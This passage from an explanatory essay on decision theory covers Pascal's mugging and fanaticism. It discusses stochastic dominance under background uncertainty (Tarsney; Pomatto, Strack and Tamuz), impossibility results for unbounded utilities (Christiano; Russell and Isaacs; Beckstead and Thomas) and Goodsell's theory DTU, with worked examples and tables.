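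Statewise dominance requires less, because the agent only has to rank the two outcomes that her options yield in the same state. Suppose one option gives her a place to study either music or medicine, depending on the coin, and another gives her the same place in each state plus a grant. She can choose the option with the grant without comparing music with medicine.

Cutoff rules require more than a ranking of outcomes, because the agent has to add and subtract utilities. Suppose the mugger offers a kind of experience she has never had, and she finds any value between 10^15 and 10^30 units reasonable. At the low end, a 10^-20 chance of it is worth 10^-5 of a unit, which is less than the payment, so she should refuse. At the high end, paying is better by about 10^10 units. If she ranks options only when every reasonable scale agrees, she can't rank paying against refusing, even though nothing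 in the problem is infinite. This isn't a lasting defence against the mugger, who can offer something worth more than 10^20 units on all her scales.

Outcomes that are infinitely better than others cause a different problem. Goodsell leaves them out to simplify the mathematics and says there is no philosophical reason to. An agent who ranks salvation above every finite reward can still check for dominance, but she can't add salvation to a running total as a real number.

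Even an agent who can rank all outcomes may be unable to rank all options. The argument about the alternating game shows that the game is neither better nor worse than 1/2, but it is equal to 1/2 only if we assume a complete ranking. On Meacham's theory, which allows gaps in the ranking, the alternating game's tails are unstable, so a remote chance of playing it after paying the mugger makes both paying and refusing permissible.

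The table shows what each approach depends on.

| Approach | Order or cutoff | Zero and unit | Pairing of states | Ranking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statewise dominance | No effect | No effect | Matters | Outcomes in the same state |
| Stochastic dominance | No effect | No effect | No effect | All outcomes, unless the agent tests sets |
| Colyvan's relative expectations | No effect where defined | No effect | Matters | Numerical utilities |
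| Easwaran's principal values | Same cutoff for gains and losses | No effect if tails are stable | No effect | Numerical utilities |
| Vallentyne and Lauwers's ranges | Cutoff on differences | No effect | Matters | Numerical utilities |
| Meacham's sorted differences | Cutoff on differences, if their sum isn't finite | No effect | No effect | Numerical utilities |
| Most probable or simplest hypothesis first | Matters | No effect | Matters | Numerical utilities |
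| Goodsell's symmetry principles | No effect | No effect, by assumption | No effect | Numerical utilities and a complete ranking of options |

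## Adding uncertainty about the rest of the world

An agent who uses stochastic dominance doesn't have to choose an order or a cutoff, but the rule settles few choices. It doesn't even require the walker to take his umbrella. Tarsney argues that it settles many more once agents account for how little they know about the rest of the world.

He defends stochastic dominance as a complete theory of rational choice. On this theory, an agent may choose an option if and only if no alternative stochastically dominates it. Almost everyone accepts half of this, that she shouldn't choose a dominated option. The radical half is that she may choose any other. In a choice between two options, she therefore has to take one only if it dominates the other. (The version discussed here is from August 2020, when the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford had it as a working paper.)

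### How the background can matter

Tarsney divides the value of an outcome into what the chosen option yields and the background, which is the value the world contains apart from the present choice. The background includes things such as the welfare of people long dead, of animals, and of any beings in distant galaxies. He assumes that the value of the outcome is the sum of the two parts, and that the background is independent of which option the agent chooses and how that option turns out.

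The background matters even though it is the same whatever the agent does. Tarsney's simplest example shows why. An agent can either do nothing or take a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. Without the background, neither option dominates, because the gamble is more likely to yield at least 2 and doing nothing is more likely to yield at least 0.

When the background is uncertain, the gamble can change whether total value reaches a given level, x. It lifts the total to at least x if the background is within 2 units below x and the gamble saves two people. It drops the total below x if the background is within 1 unit above x and the gamble kills someone. Each result of the gamble has probability 1/2, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching x if the background is more likely to be in the two-unit stretch below x than in the one-unit stretch above it. The lower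 stretch is twice as long, so it is more probable unless the probability density, the height of the background's curve, more than doubles within those 3 units. If the density never changes that fast, the gamble improves the chance of reaching each level, and so it dominates.

Tarsney's *Sufficiency Theorem* generalises this. For two options A and B, plot the chance that each option's own payoff reaches each level. Let U be the area where A's curve is higher and D the area where B's is higher, so that U − D is A's advantage in expected utility. A dominates B if

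U / D > the largest ratio between the background's densities at two points no further apart than the range of payoffs.

In the example, U is 1, D is 1/2 and the range is 3 units, which gives the factor of 2.

For the theorem to be widely useful, the background must have what Tarsney calls large tails, meaning that its density never falls faster than some fixed proportional rate. The borderline case is the Laplace distribution, which looks like two exponential curves back to back. Centred on zero, it has density (1/2s)e^(−|x|/s), where the scale s measures its spread. As a background with large tails is stretched, the ratio on the right approaches 1, and any option with a higher expectation eventually dominates.

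The background uncertainty often doesn't have to be very wide for dominance to nearly agree with expected value. Tarsney uses a Laplace background with a 95 per cent chance of lying between −500 and 500 lives, which gives a scale of about 167. He keeps the 1/2 chance of causing a death but varies the chance of saving two people. The gamble has positive expected value if that chance is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if the chance is above about 0.2523. But if the possible gain is 2,000 lives instead of two, the gamble has positive expected value above 0.00025 and dominates only above about 0.0030, a threshold twelve times as high.

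The same background makes a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 lives dominate a 0.51 chance of saving 10. The walker's case requires even less background uncertainty, since a Laplace distribution with a scale of 13 units is enough for taking the umbrella (5 units for certain) to dominate leaving it at home (a 0.4 chance of 10 units).

### The noise theorem

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) independently discovered the same effect in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*. They proved that for any X and Y with finite expectations, if X has the higher expectation, there is some random quantity Z, independent of both, such that X + Z stochastically dominates Y + Z. Conversely, an independent Z with a finite expectation can make X + Z dominate Y + Z only if X has the higher expectation.

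Because X has the higher expectation, its advantages outweigh its disadvantages when added up across all levels. Adding noise replaces the comparison at each level with an average over many levels. If the noise is spread widely enough, the advantages outweigh the disadvantages near the middle. Making this hold everywhere, including the far tails, is harder, so Pomatto and colleagues build a noise distribution that is mostly normal but has a small admixture of noise with thicker tails. Adding further independent noise never undoes the dominance. So for any finite list of gambles whose expectations all differ, a single background can make each gamble dominate those with lower expectations, provided the gambles' tails are thin enough for every moment to be finite.

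In one of their examples, a bet wins $12 or loses $10 with equal probability. Background risk with a standard deviation of $3,525 can make taking the bet dominate refusing it. They point out that people face risks of that size from unemployment and house prices.

The theorem also applies to the mugger's offer. Paying has the higher expectation, so some background makes paying dominate. But in the theorem, the background is chosen to suit a given gamble. An agent who meets a mugger already has a background, and the mugger chooses the prize.

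### Why a bigger prize may not help

Suppose the agent gives up an amount c for a chance p of a reward so large that it lifts her total above any level she considers. Let F(x) be the probability that the background value is below x.

- Paying lifts her to level x if the background is below x and the mugger delivers, which has probability p × F(x).
- Paying drops her below x if the background is between x and x + c and he doesn't deliver, which has probability (1 − p) × (F(x + c) − F(x)).

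For paying to dominate, the first probability must be at least as large as the second at every level. Dividing both by (1 − p) × F(x) gives

p/(1 − p) ≥ F(x + c)/F(x) − 1, for every x.

With a Laplace background of scale s, F(x) is (1/2)e^(x/s) for every x up to zero. So for every level at or below −c, the ratio F(x + c)/F(x) is e^(c/s). It is smaller at higher levels, which leaves one condition:

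p/(1 − p) ≥ e^(c/s) − 1.

If c is 1 and s is 1,000, p must be at least about 0.001 for the agent to be obliged to pay. Any actual reward is finite and helps slightly less than the idealised one, so it requires a slightly higher probability. At a probability of 10^-20, no prize the mugger names can oblige the agent to pay. This is how Tarsney answers Bostrom's mugger. Pascal can refuse if he believes the mugger's reliability falls below a fixed threshold, even if it doesn't shrink in proportion to the mugger's promises.

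For a finite reward V, the exact condition with a Laplace background is

p ≥ (1 − e^(−c/s)) / (1 − e^(−V/s)).

When V is much larger than s, the denominator is almost 1 and the prize hardly matters. When s is much larger than V, the right-hand side is close to c/V, the probability at which paying breaks even in expectation. For the running example, where c is 1 and V is 10^30, the condition gives these thresholds:

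| Scale of the background | Paying dominates if p is at least about |
|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10^-3 |
| 10^9 | 10^-9 |
| 10^20 | 10^-20 |
| 10^40 | 10^-30 |

A normal background, however wide, never makes paying dominate. The density of a normal distribution falls proportionally faster further into the tails, so F(x + c)/F(x) grows without limit as x decreases. The next table shows the odds of delivery, p/(1 − p), required at various levels when paying costs 1 unit.

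| Level of total value | Laplace, scale 1,000 | Normal, standard deviation 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0008 |
| −1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0015 |
| −5,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0052 |
| −100,000 | 0.0010 | 0.105 |
| −1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 1.72 |

Odds of 1.72 mean a 63 per cent chance of delivery, and lower levels demand still more. (The St Petersburg prize fails as a background for a similar reason. It never pays less than 2 units, so F(2) is zero and the ratio is infinite.)

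The verdict can depend on very remote levels, which is uncomfortable. With a normal background and a 10 per cent chance of a vast reward, paying fails to dominate only because of levels about 105 standard deviations below the average, and the background has a probability of roughly 10^-2,400 of falling that low. Tarsney's best answer is that an agent who isn't sure which distribution is right should average over the candidates. Far enough out, the candidate with the thickest tails determines the shape of the average, so even a little credence in a Laplace distribution gives the average large tails.

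Refusing doesn't dominate either. With a Laplace background of scale 1,000, the agent has almost no chance of a total of at least 5 × 10^29 if she refuses, and a chance of about 10^-20 if she pays. But paying lowers her chance of a total of at least zero from 0.5 to about 0.4995. Each option gives her a better chance of reaching some totals, so on Tarsney's theory she may do either.

### How wide is the background?

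Tarsney gives a rule of thumb for when a long shot at something astronomically better can dominate a sure benefit. The long shot's probability must be at least roughly the sure benefit divided by the interquartile range of the background, which is the width of the middle half of its distribution. If that range is 10^9 lives, for example, a long shot needs a probability of at least about 10^-8 to dominate saving 10 lives.

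He thinks that 10^9 lives is a conservative minimum for anyone who cares about the total value in the universe. About 10^11 humans and perhaps more than 10^21 vertebrates have lived, and we don't know whether their lives were good or bad on average. We also don't know how large the universe is. Cosmologists have used a prior for its volume V whose density falls only as V^(−5/3), which gives far thicker tails than a Laplace distribution.

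If the average welfare of the universe's inhabitants might be positive or negative, a prior like that leaves every act with an undefined expectation. Stochastic dominance can still rank some acts, and the same uncertainty helps it do so. Tarsney says less about a universe that might be infinite, but he shows that if two options have the same chances of infinitely good and infinitely bad totals, the agent can ignore those chances and compare the finite outcomes.

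In the mugging, the worry is that background uncertainty may be wide enough to require Pascal to hand over his wallet. In Bostrom's dialogue, the wallet is worth one happy day and the chance of the reward is 10^-16. If Pascal cares only about his own life, and his uncertainty about it has a scale of 10,000 days, the threshold is 10^-4. The chance of the reward is below that, so he may keep his wallet. An impartial agent with a background range of 10^9 lives, or about 3 × 10^13 days, has a threshold of about 5 × 10^-14 and may also keep it. But if the range is 5 × 10^11 lives, she has to hand it over. For the running example, with a happy day as the unit, the critical range is about 5 × 10^15 lives. An agent's uncertainty exceeds that if she can't tell whether 10^21 vertebrate lives were each worth plus or minus a hundred-thousandth of a human life.

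Tarsney expects his theory to require some gambles that look Pascalian, and says that this would be an important discovery, not an objection. This is consistent, since the case for avoiding dominated options is stronger than most people's intuitions about tiny probabilities. But an agent who adopted the theory so that she could refuse the mugger may be able to refuse him only if she cares about less of the universe.

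A wide range of possible backgrounds doesn't guarantee that paying dominates, however, because probability can still be concentrated in part of that range. Suppose the agent gives a 10 per cent chance to a Laplace background with a scale of 10^9 units and a 90 per cent chance to a vastly wider one, both centred on zero. The probability that the background lies between 0 and 1 is then about 5 × 10^-11, so paying 1 unit lowers her chance of reaching zero by about that much. The reward raises that chance by only p/2. Paying therefore can't dominate unless p is at least 10^-10, however wide the second background is. She may refuse the mugger as long as she takes seriously some view on which the total is fairly predictable, for instance because animals don't count.

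The calculations also assume that the background is independent of the gamble. That is doubtful when the same unknown affects both. For example, if the mugger promises to create happy simulated minds, the value of his reward depends on whether such minds can be conscious, and the amount of value elsewhere may depend on that too.

### The Egyptology objection

Critics object to some theories because they make a choice depend on things it can't affect. Philosophers first raised a version of this complaint against averageism, the view that a world is better the higher the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. If averageism is true, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson directs the complaint at people who reject fanaticism.

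Wilkinson compares a sure benefit with a tiny chance of a vast prize, then adds a wide, independent uncertainty about events in ancient Egypt. The risky option now stochastically dominates. If events in Egypt are irrelevant, the risky option must also have been better without the added uncertainty. Since the argument works for any probability above zero, fanaticism follows. Wilkinson says that a Laplace distribution is wide enough if its scale is the sure benefit divided by the probability, but that works only if the prize is large enough. With a 10 per cent chance and a sure benefit of 1, the prize must be at least about 30, although anything above 10 is better in expectation. Fanaticism needs only some large enough prize, so the argument survives. In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020), Wilkinson had already concluded that fanaticism is more plausible than letting our choices depend on events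 in Egypt.

Tarsney's theory lets what an agent ought to do depend on her uncertainty about things she can't change, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Suppose two agents who differ only in how much they know about such things can each pay 1 unit for a 1 per cent chance of an enormous reward. The first agent's background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1,000, so her threshold is 0.1 per cent and she must pay. The second has studied so much history and astronomy that her scale is only 10, so her threshold is 9.5 per cent and she may refuse.

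In reply, Tarsney imagines Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, making the only choice he will ever make. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 0.1 chance of 1,500 years and otherwise nothing. Tarsney thinks he may choose either. Tarsney then adds a magic box. After Methuselah chooses, it will draw a number from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000 and add that many happy years to his result, or unhappy years if the number is negative. Without the box, he could defend the safe option by saying that it guaranteed him 100 happy years. The box removes that guarantee, and his chance of at least 100 happy years is now 50 per cent if he plays safe and 50.2 per cent if he gambles. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching every other total, so he should take it.

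This is a good reply, because it shows that a background nobody can influence may remove the only reason for playing safe. But suppose Methuselah could read the box's number before choosing. Whatever the number was, he would then know his background exactly and would be allowed to choose either option. So he must gamble if he doesn't look, even though he knows he would be allowed to play safe if he did. This is consistent, since he could also gamble after looking. But if he looks and plays safe whatever number he sees, his chances of each outcome are the same as if he had played safe without looking, which he wasn't allowed to do.

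Tarsney says the same about Alice, a utilitarian whose choice will produce those happy years for other people and whose background is the welfare of everyone else in the universe. Her case is less clear, because the safe option still guarantees that she will add 100 happy years, whatever happens in distant galaxies. If she cares about the difference she makes, she can subtract the background, and then neither option dominates. But for every level of total value, the safe option gives the world a lower chance of reaching it. Choosing it seems hard for a utilitarian to justify, since she is supposed to care about that total. Someone who mainly cares about her own contribution has less reason to accept Tarsney's reply.

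### Terrible gambles

Tarsney's theory permits an agent with no background uncertainty to make some very foolish choices. She may give up a certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,001, since only the gamble can save 1,001. She may also accept a 1/2 chance of losing 10^20 units to avoid a sure loss of 10.

A small amount of uncertainty is enough to rule these gambles out. With a Laplace background, saving 1,000 lives for certain dominates a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,001 once the scale reaches about 0.22 of a life. The sure loss of 10 units dominates the even chance of losing 10^20 once the scale reaches about 14.4 units. Tarsney argues that even people who care only about themselves or their village are more uncertain than this about most of what matters to them, so it is likely that no actual agent is permitted to take either gamble.

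Methuselah without his box is a harder case. Tarsney's theory would permit him to give up 1,000 happy years for a 1 per cent chance of 1,001, and that seems wrong even though he is alone in the universe. The gamble is surely bad because he would probably lose the 1,000 years. Tarsney can say that his theory forbids the gamble in every situation people actually face, but not that it forbids it for this reason.

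The threshold that lets the agent refuse the mugger also applies to disasters. Suppose her background uncertainty has a scale of 1,000, and she can give up 1 unit to remove a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing 10^30 units. Giving up the unit dominates only if the chance of disaster is at least about 1 in 1,000, so she may accept the risk, even though its expected loss is 5 × 10^26 units. She could still accept it if the possible loss were larger.

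## Test the rule for contradictions

An agent who ranks options only by stochastic dominance can't rank each of two options above the other, since one option's chance of reaching a given utility can't be both higher and lower than the other's. But most people who accept stochastic dominance also accept a similar-sounding principle. If two gambles are made up of matching parts, and every part of one is better than the matching part of the other, then the whole gamble is better too. This principle is standard in expected utility theory when there are finitely many parts, but it conflicts with unbounded utility when there are infinitely many.

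### A lottery that is better than itself

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives the conflict from three assumptions about an agent's preferences between lotteries:

- *Antisymmetry.* She never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- *Unbounded utilities.* There is a baseline outcome and an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. That is, she prefers an even chance of the baseline or the next outcome to having any given outcome for sure. She also prefers an even chance of the baseline or the first outcome to the baseline for sure.
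- *Dominance.* Take two lists of lotteries, A₁, A₂, … and B₁, B₂, …, and probabilities p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. If she prefers each B to the matching A, she prefers the mixture that gives each B with its probability p to the mixture that gives each A with the same probability.

He doesn't assume that she has a utility function, that she can rank every pair of lotteries or that her preferences are transitive.

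To see the proof in numbers, let the baseline be worth 0 and the outcomes 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. A random draw picks one row of this endless table:

| Row | Probability of the row | Left lottery | Right lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 or 1, with equal chances |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 or 3, with equal chances |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 0 or 9, with equal chances |
| 4 | 1/16 | 9 | 0 or 27, with equal chances |

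1. In every row she prefers the right-hand entry, by the assumption of unbounded utilities. It is worth 0.5 against 0 in row 1, 1.5 against 1 in row 2, and so on.
2. By dominance, she therefore prefers the right lottery as a whole.
3. The left lottery gives 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on.
4. The right lottery gives 0 half the time in every row, so with probability 1/2 overall. It gives 1 half the time in row 1, so with probability 1/4, and 3 half the time in row 2, so with probability 1/8. These are the left lottery's probabilities exactly.
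5. So she prefers a lottery to itself, which antisymmetry rules out.

The argument fails if the table has a last row. With four rows, only the right lottery offers a chance at the prize of 27, so preferring it isn't odd. In the endless table, every prize on the right also appears on the left, one row further down.

Stochastic dominance compares only final outcomes. Both lotteries have the same chance of reaching every level, so it ranks neither above the other and doesn't cause the contradiction. Christiano's principle also applies when the parts are themselves lotteries, and the proof depends on this.

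Things get worse if losses are unbounded too. Suppose a lottery gives 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. The results contribute

0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.69, 2.53, …

to the expectation. If the agent groups the first result with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, every group is worse than nothing. If she leaves the first result by itself and groups the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on, every group is better than nothing. To get a contradiction, Christiano now needs only a weak kind of dominance, on which a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some outcome is itself better than that outcome, and likewise for worse.

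He says the easiest way out is to give up unbounded utilities, but an agent who really has such preferences can't just decide not to have them. His drastic suggestion for her is to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty and find another way to compare uncertain situations. In a later addition to the post, he is more sympathetic to giving up dominance, which seems the smaller sacrifice.

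### An offer to switch

The same conflict arises in a simple trade. An agent holds a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tells her what she has won, then offers to swap the prize for a half chance of playing a new game. If she has won 1,024 units, she will accept, because the half chance has infinite expected utility. She would accept even if the new game ended after 2,050 flips, since a half chance of that game is worth 1,025 units. She would accept a similar offer whatever she had won.

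If she will swap no matter what she learns, it seems she might as well swap before she learns it. But then she would be giving up a ticket for a half chance of an identical ticket, which is a stochastically dominated option.

A dealer could make money from this. He tells the agent her prize and offers her a new ticket in exchange for the prize and 1 unit. She prefers the new ticket, even at that price, to any prize she might have won. So she accepts, he tells her the new prize, and he repeats the offer. After 100 rounds she has paid 100 units and holds a ticket just like the one she started with.

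The dealer needs unlimited funds, though. If he can pay out no more than 2^40 units, about a trillion, a new ticket is worth only 41 units. The agent will then keep any prize of 64 or more, which one ticket in 32 pays. Until she wins one, each swap is a good bet. So the pump isn't much of a practical threat. It matters because the agent's preferences before she looks conflict with those she knows she will have afterwards.

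### Worth more than anything it can pay

Russell and Isaacs give a similar story about Lin, who values every dollar equally. She has a St Petersburg ticket, and a stranger across town offers to swap it for another St Petersburg ticket plus $100. The round trip costs $50, so she goes. On the doorstep she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won. By doing what she preferred at each point, she was sure to end up worse off than if she had stayed home.

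Planning ahead doesn't solve Lin's problem. Suppose the stranger will visit her unless she pays $50 to stop him. If he comes, he will tell her what her own ticket has won and then offer to swap tickets for $100. Lin knows that she would accept, whatever the news. From where she stands now, keeping her ticket and losing $50 is better than swapping and losing $100, so she pays him to stay away. She could have kept both the ticket and the $50 by letting him in and turning him down, but she can't trust herself to do that. (She could resolve in advance to refuse and then stick to it. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, since her decision theory would no longer guide any choice except the first.)

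They trace the trouble to what they call an *improper* prospect, one that is better than every outcome it could have or worse than every outcome it could have. The St Petersburg gamble is better than all its prizes. Lin's preferences therefore violate the *Countable Sure-Thing Principle*:

> Divide the possibilities into a finite or infinite list of cases, each with positive probability. If A is at least as good as B in every case and better in at least one, then A is better than B.

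Lin can group the possible outcomes by how much her own ticket wins. Within each group her ticket is worth a fixed sum, so the stranger's ticket is better. She can also group the outcomes by how much the stranger's ticket wins, and then her own ticket is better in every group. The principle therefore implies that each ticket is better than the other.

The finite version of the principle goes back to Leonard Savage and is central to expected utility theory. Its defenders point out that people who violate it choose dominated plans and pay to avoid information, as Lin does. Russell and Isaacs conclude that anyone who accepts the finite principle for these reasons should accept the countable one too. Some philosophers reply that Lin's choices are like the moves of two different players, each of whom acts rationally even though the result is bad for both. But if that excuses Lin, it also excuses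 people who violate the finite principle. This argument is strong because it leaves little room for keeping Savage's principle while rejecting the countable one.

An agent who accepts the countable principle can still regard some outcomes as infinitely good. In Russell and Isaacs's example, Maggie prefers any increase in her chance of a trip to the aquarium, however small, to any increase in her chance of a trip to the park, and her preferences obey the principle. The principle does, however, rule out an infinite series of options, each at least twice as good as the last relative to some baseline. The mugger needs such a series to always have a better offer.

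Yet Russell and Isaacs say they aren't sure what to think, because a limit on value has strange results too. They quote Vann McGee, who points out that a person with bounded utility must be willing to trade a thousand years of bliss for a Snickers bar today, if the bliss would start far enough in the future.

### The devil's trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) reaches a similar impasse without infinite gambles. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Every trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working.

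Any theory of how good such tickets are must have at least one of three features:

- *Recklessness.* For any finite payoff and any positive probability, however small, there is some finite payoff such that having that chance of it is better than having the original payoff for sure.
- *Timidity.* At some point even a slight drop in probability outweighs any increase in the payoff, however strictly we interpret "slight". More exactly, there is a payoff x and two close probabilities, p and a slightly lower q, such that x with probability p is no worse than any finite payoff with probability q.
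- *Non-transitivity.* For some options, A is better than B and B is better than C, but A isn't better than C.

If timidity is false, the devil can always find a payoff that makes the next small drop in probability worthwhile. Finitely many small drops take the probability from 1 to any positive number. If "better than" is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, which is recklessness.

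Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism, so an agent with unbounded utility who maximises expected value is reckless. If she values every extra year equally, she must take all 50,000 trades. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible for many goods, and they aren't inclined to give up transitivity either.

Tarsney's theory, on which an agent may choose any option that isn't stochastically dominated, is timid. Without background uncertainty, the dying person may refuse the very first trade, because only the original ticket guarantees a year. Background uncertainty delays the problem. With a Laplace background whose scale is 1,000 years, she may refuse the next trade once she holds the ticket for 10,000 years. Losing that ticket would lower her total by ten times the scale, so the extra 0.1 per cent chance of losing it makes very low totals more likely, however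 large the new prize. The theory permits her to refuse these trades but doesn't require it, so its timidity is a less serious fault than it sounds.

### Separability, reflection and fanaticism

Some philosophers argue for fanaticism from principles that seem unrelated to huge stakes. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examines an argument of Beckstead and Thomas's that relies on *separability*, the principle that X is better than Y if and only if X together with a further prospect A is better than Y together with A. In the argument, A is whatever happens in a distant galaxy, and only the number of happy lives matters.

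Suppose X creates a vast number of lives, N, with probability 0.999, and Y creates a smaller number, n, in the remaining 0.1 per cent of cases. X is better by a modest principle called *More is Better*, which holds that a much higher chance of many more lives is better than a much lower chance of fewer. Now suppose the distant galaxy contains n lives in exactly the states where X would succeed, and none otherwise. With the galaxy included, X gives n + N lives with probability 0.999, and Y gives n lives for certain. By separability, X is still better. This is the devil's first trade, and the agent can justify the later ones in the same way, so fanaticism follows by transitivity.

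Russell thinks the argument fails, because separability contradicts stochastic dominance. The proof adapts Seidenfeld and colleagues' argument about the plain, heads and tails games, and uses three lotteries. W creates 2^n lives if a coin first lands heads on flip n. X and Y have the same probabilities as W but create one fewer life at every level, so W stochastically dominates both. Separability then implies that having W here and another W in a distant galaxy is better than having X here and W there, which is better than having X here and Y there.

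An extra coin now decides which of X and Y creates 1 life and which creates 2^(n+1) − 1, as the dime did for the heads and tails games. Together, X and Y always create 2^(n+1) lives, and so do two copies of W. If the first heads comes on flip 3, for example, X and Y create 1 + 15 = 16 lives and the two copies of W create 8 + 8 = 16. Two copies of W are therefore better than X and Y together, even though both pairs have the same result in every state.

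An agent who relies on stochastic dominance alone avoids the contradiction at the first step. Two copies of W are certain to create at least 4 lives, while X and W together have only a 3/4 chance of that. But X and W have a 3/4 chance of creating at least 5, compared with 1/2 for two copies of W. Neither pair dominates the other, even though W dominates X. So she has to accept that replacing one part of the world with something better, while leaving the rest alone, doesn't always give her a better option.

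Wilkinson's Indology argument for fanaticism relies on a different principle, about what an agent would prefer if she learned more. Russell finds this kind of principle inconsistent with fanaticism. In the version called *negative reflection*, if X isn't better than Y given any possible answer to some question, then X isn't better than Y.

Fanaticism guarantees that for each number n, there is a payoff so large that a 1/2^n chance of it is better than n lives for sure. A gamble that gives the nth payoff with probability 1/2^n, for every n, is therefore better than any finite number of lives. Suppose an agent compares two independent copies of this gamble, with one life added to every outcome of the first. By stochastic dominance, the first is better. But once the agent learns how many lives the first creates, the second is better, whatever the number. Negative reflection then implies that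 the first isn't better, which contradicts stochastic dominance.

| Premises | Result |
|---|---|
| More is Better, separability and transitivity | Fanaticism |
| Stochastic dominance and separability | Contradiction |
| Stochastic dominance, negative reflection and fanaticism | Contradiction |

(The results involving separability assume that only the number of happy lives matters, and the contradictions also require lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes.)

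None of this shows that fanaticism is false. Russell notes that restricted versions of separability and reflection, together with stronger premises elsewhere, still support it. But the arguments were appealing because their principles were simple and general, and they lose that advantage if the principles need ad hoc exceptions for certain infinite lotteries. Neither argument persuades Russell, and he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

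### Testing the backup rule

Sempere proposed using expected utility where it ranks the options and dominance where it doesn't. Combining two rules can produce a cycle, in which A beats B by one rule, B beats C by the other, and C beats A, but this combination does not.

Suppose A has higher expected utility than B, and B stochastically dominates C. B's expectation is lower than A's, so B's probability-weighted gains have a finite total. C's gains can't total more than B's, because B is at least as likely as C to reach any given level of utility. So C's expectation exists and is no higher than B's, which means A has higher expected utility than C. If instead A dominates B, and B has higher expected utility than C, the same reasoning applied to losses shows that A's expectation exists and is at least as high as B's, so A again has higher expected utility than C.

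To avoid contradiction, the agent mustn't treat two options as equally good just because neither dominates the other. Suppose she will receive a St Petersburg prize whatever she does, so that neither paying the mugger nor refusing him dominates. Neither dominates even if a friend offers her half a unit to refuse. If options were equally good whenever neither dominated, refusing with the half unit would be as good as paying, and paying would be as good as refusing without it. Refusing would then be equally good with or without the half unit, but it is plainly better with it. So she has to treat paying and refusing as unranked.

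The rule does less well on Savage's ordinary sure-thing principle, even with only two cases. If a coin lands heads, the walker gets the result of his umbrella decision, and if it lands tails, he gets a St Petersburg prize regardless. Taking the umbrella is better on heads and makes no difference on tails, so the principle implies that he should take it. But the backup rule doesn't rank his two options, just as it didn't when he had a remote chance of such a prize, so it is incomplete here but not contradictory.

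The rule also violates the countable principle. Lin would use dominance to decide to visit the stranger, then expected utility to decide to go home without trading. On Tarsney's theory, without background uncertainty, she would at least be free to go through with the trade, because her own ticket might win only $2 and so doesn't dominate a sure $116.

### What an agent can keep

One reply to these results is that the agent should never assign the probabilities that cause them. If very good and very bad outcomes are improbable enough, every option she considers has a finite expectation, even though utility has no limit. She can then keep all of expected utility theory, and she can keep the countable principle for the options that remain, because a finite expectation is the same however she divides it into cases. But she can no longer assume that a mixture of infinitely many acceptable options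 is itself acceptable, since a St Petersburg gamble is a mixture of this kind, built from sure prizes.

Richard Jeffrey defended something like this in 1965 by saying that anyone who offers the St Petersburg gamble is a liar, since nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell replies that the agent doesn't have to believe the offer. It is enough if her confidence that the prize will arrive falls slowly as the prize grows. Suppose she thinks a prize of 2^n has only a 1/n chance of arriving. The expectation is then

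1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

which is still infinite, although it takes about 12,000 flips to reach 10. If the chance is 1/n² instead, the expectation is about 1.64. It is hard to believe that an agent's rationality depends on which of these two rates describes her distrust. And by de Blanc's theorem, an agent who takes every computable hypothesis seriously can't meet the requirement at all if she satisfies the theorem's other assumptions.

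Some recent writers reach the same result by appealing to knowledge. If the agent knows that a fair coin won't land tails 100 times in a row, and whatever she knows has probability 1, then the larger prizes have probability 0. Goodsell objects that even if she knows this, she becomes more certain of it when the third toss lands heads, so it can't have had probability 1 beforehand.

The agent can instead keep her probabilities and apply the sure-thing principle only to finitely many cases. This blocks step 2 of Christiano's first proof and the inference from "I would swap whatever I saw" to "I should swap now". She can still use statewise and stochastic dominance, even for gambles with infinitely many outcomes, because neither requires comparing infinitely many smaller gambles.

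Goodsell has worked out this reply most fully in a theory called DTU, the subject of the 2024 article *Decision theory unbound*. DTU's axioms include unbounded utility, stochastic dominance, Savage's finite principle and a complete, transitive ranking of all options. Together they imply that the agent should maximise expected utility among options with finitely many possible outcomes, so she still pays the mugger in the original example.

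Goodsell also argues that the countable principle is the one to drop. An ordinary St Petersburg gamble offers the same prizes with the same probabilities as one that ignores the first toss and starts counting from the second. Suppose that, after the first toss, the game takes three more tosses to end. The gamble that ignores the first toss pays 8. The ordinary one pays either 2 or 16, depending on the first toss, for an average of 9. The ordinary gamble averages 1 more however many more tosses the game takes, so by the countable principle it is better. One could avoid the contradiction by denying that gambles with the same probabilities are equally good, or that an agent can rank all her options. But Goodsell shows that a contradiction remains even if both assumptions cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes.

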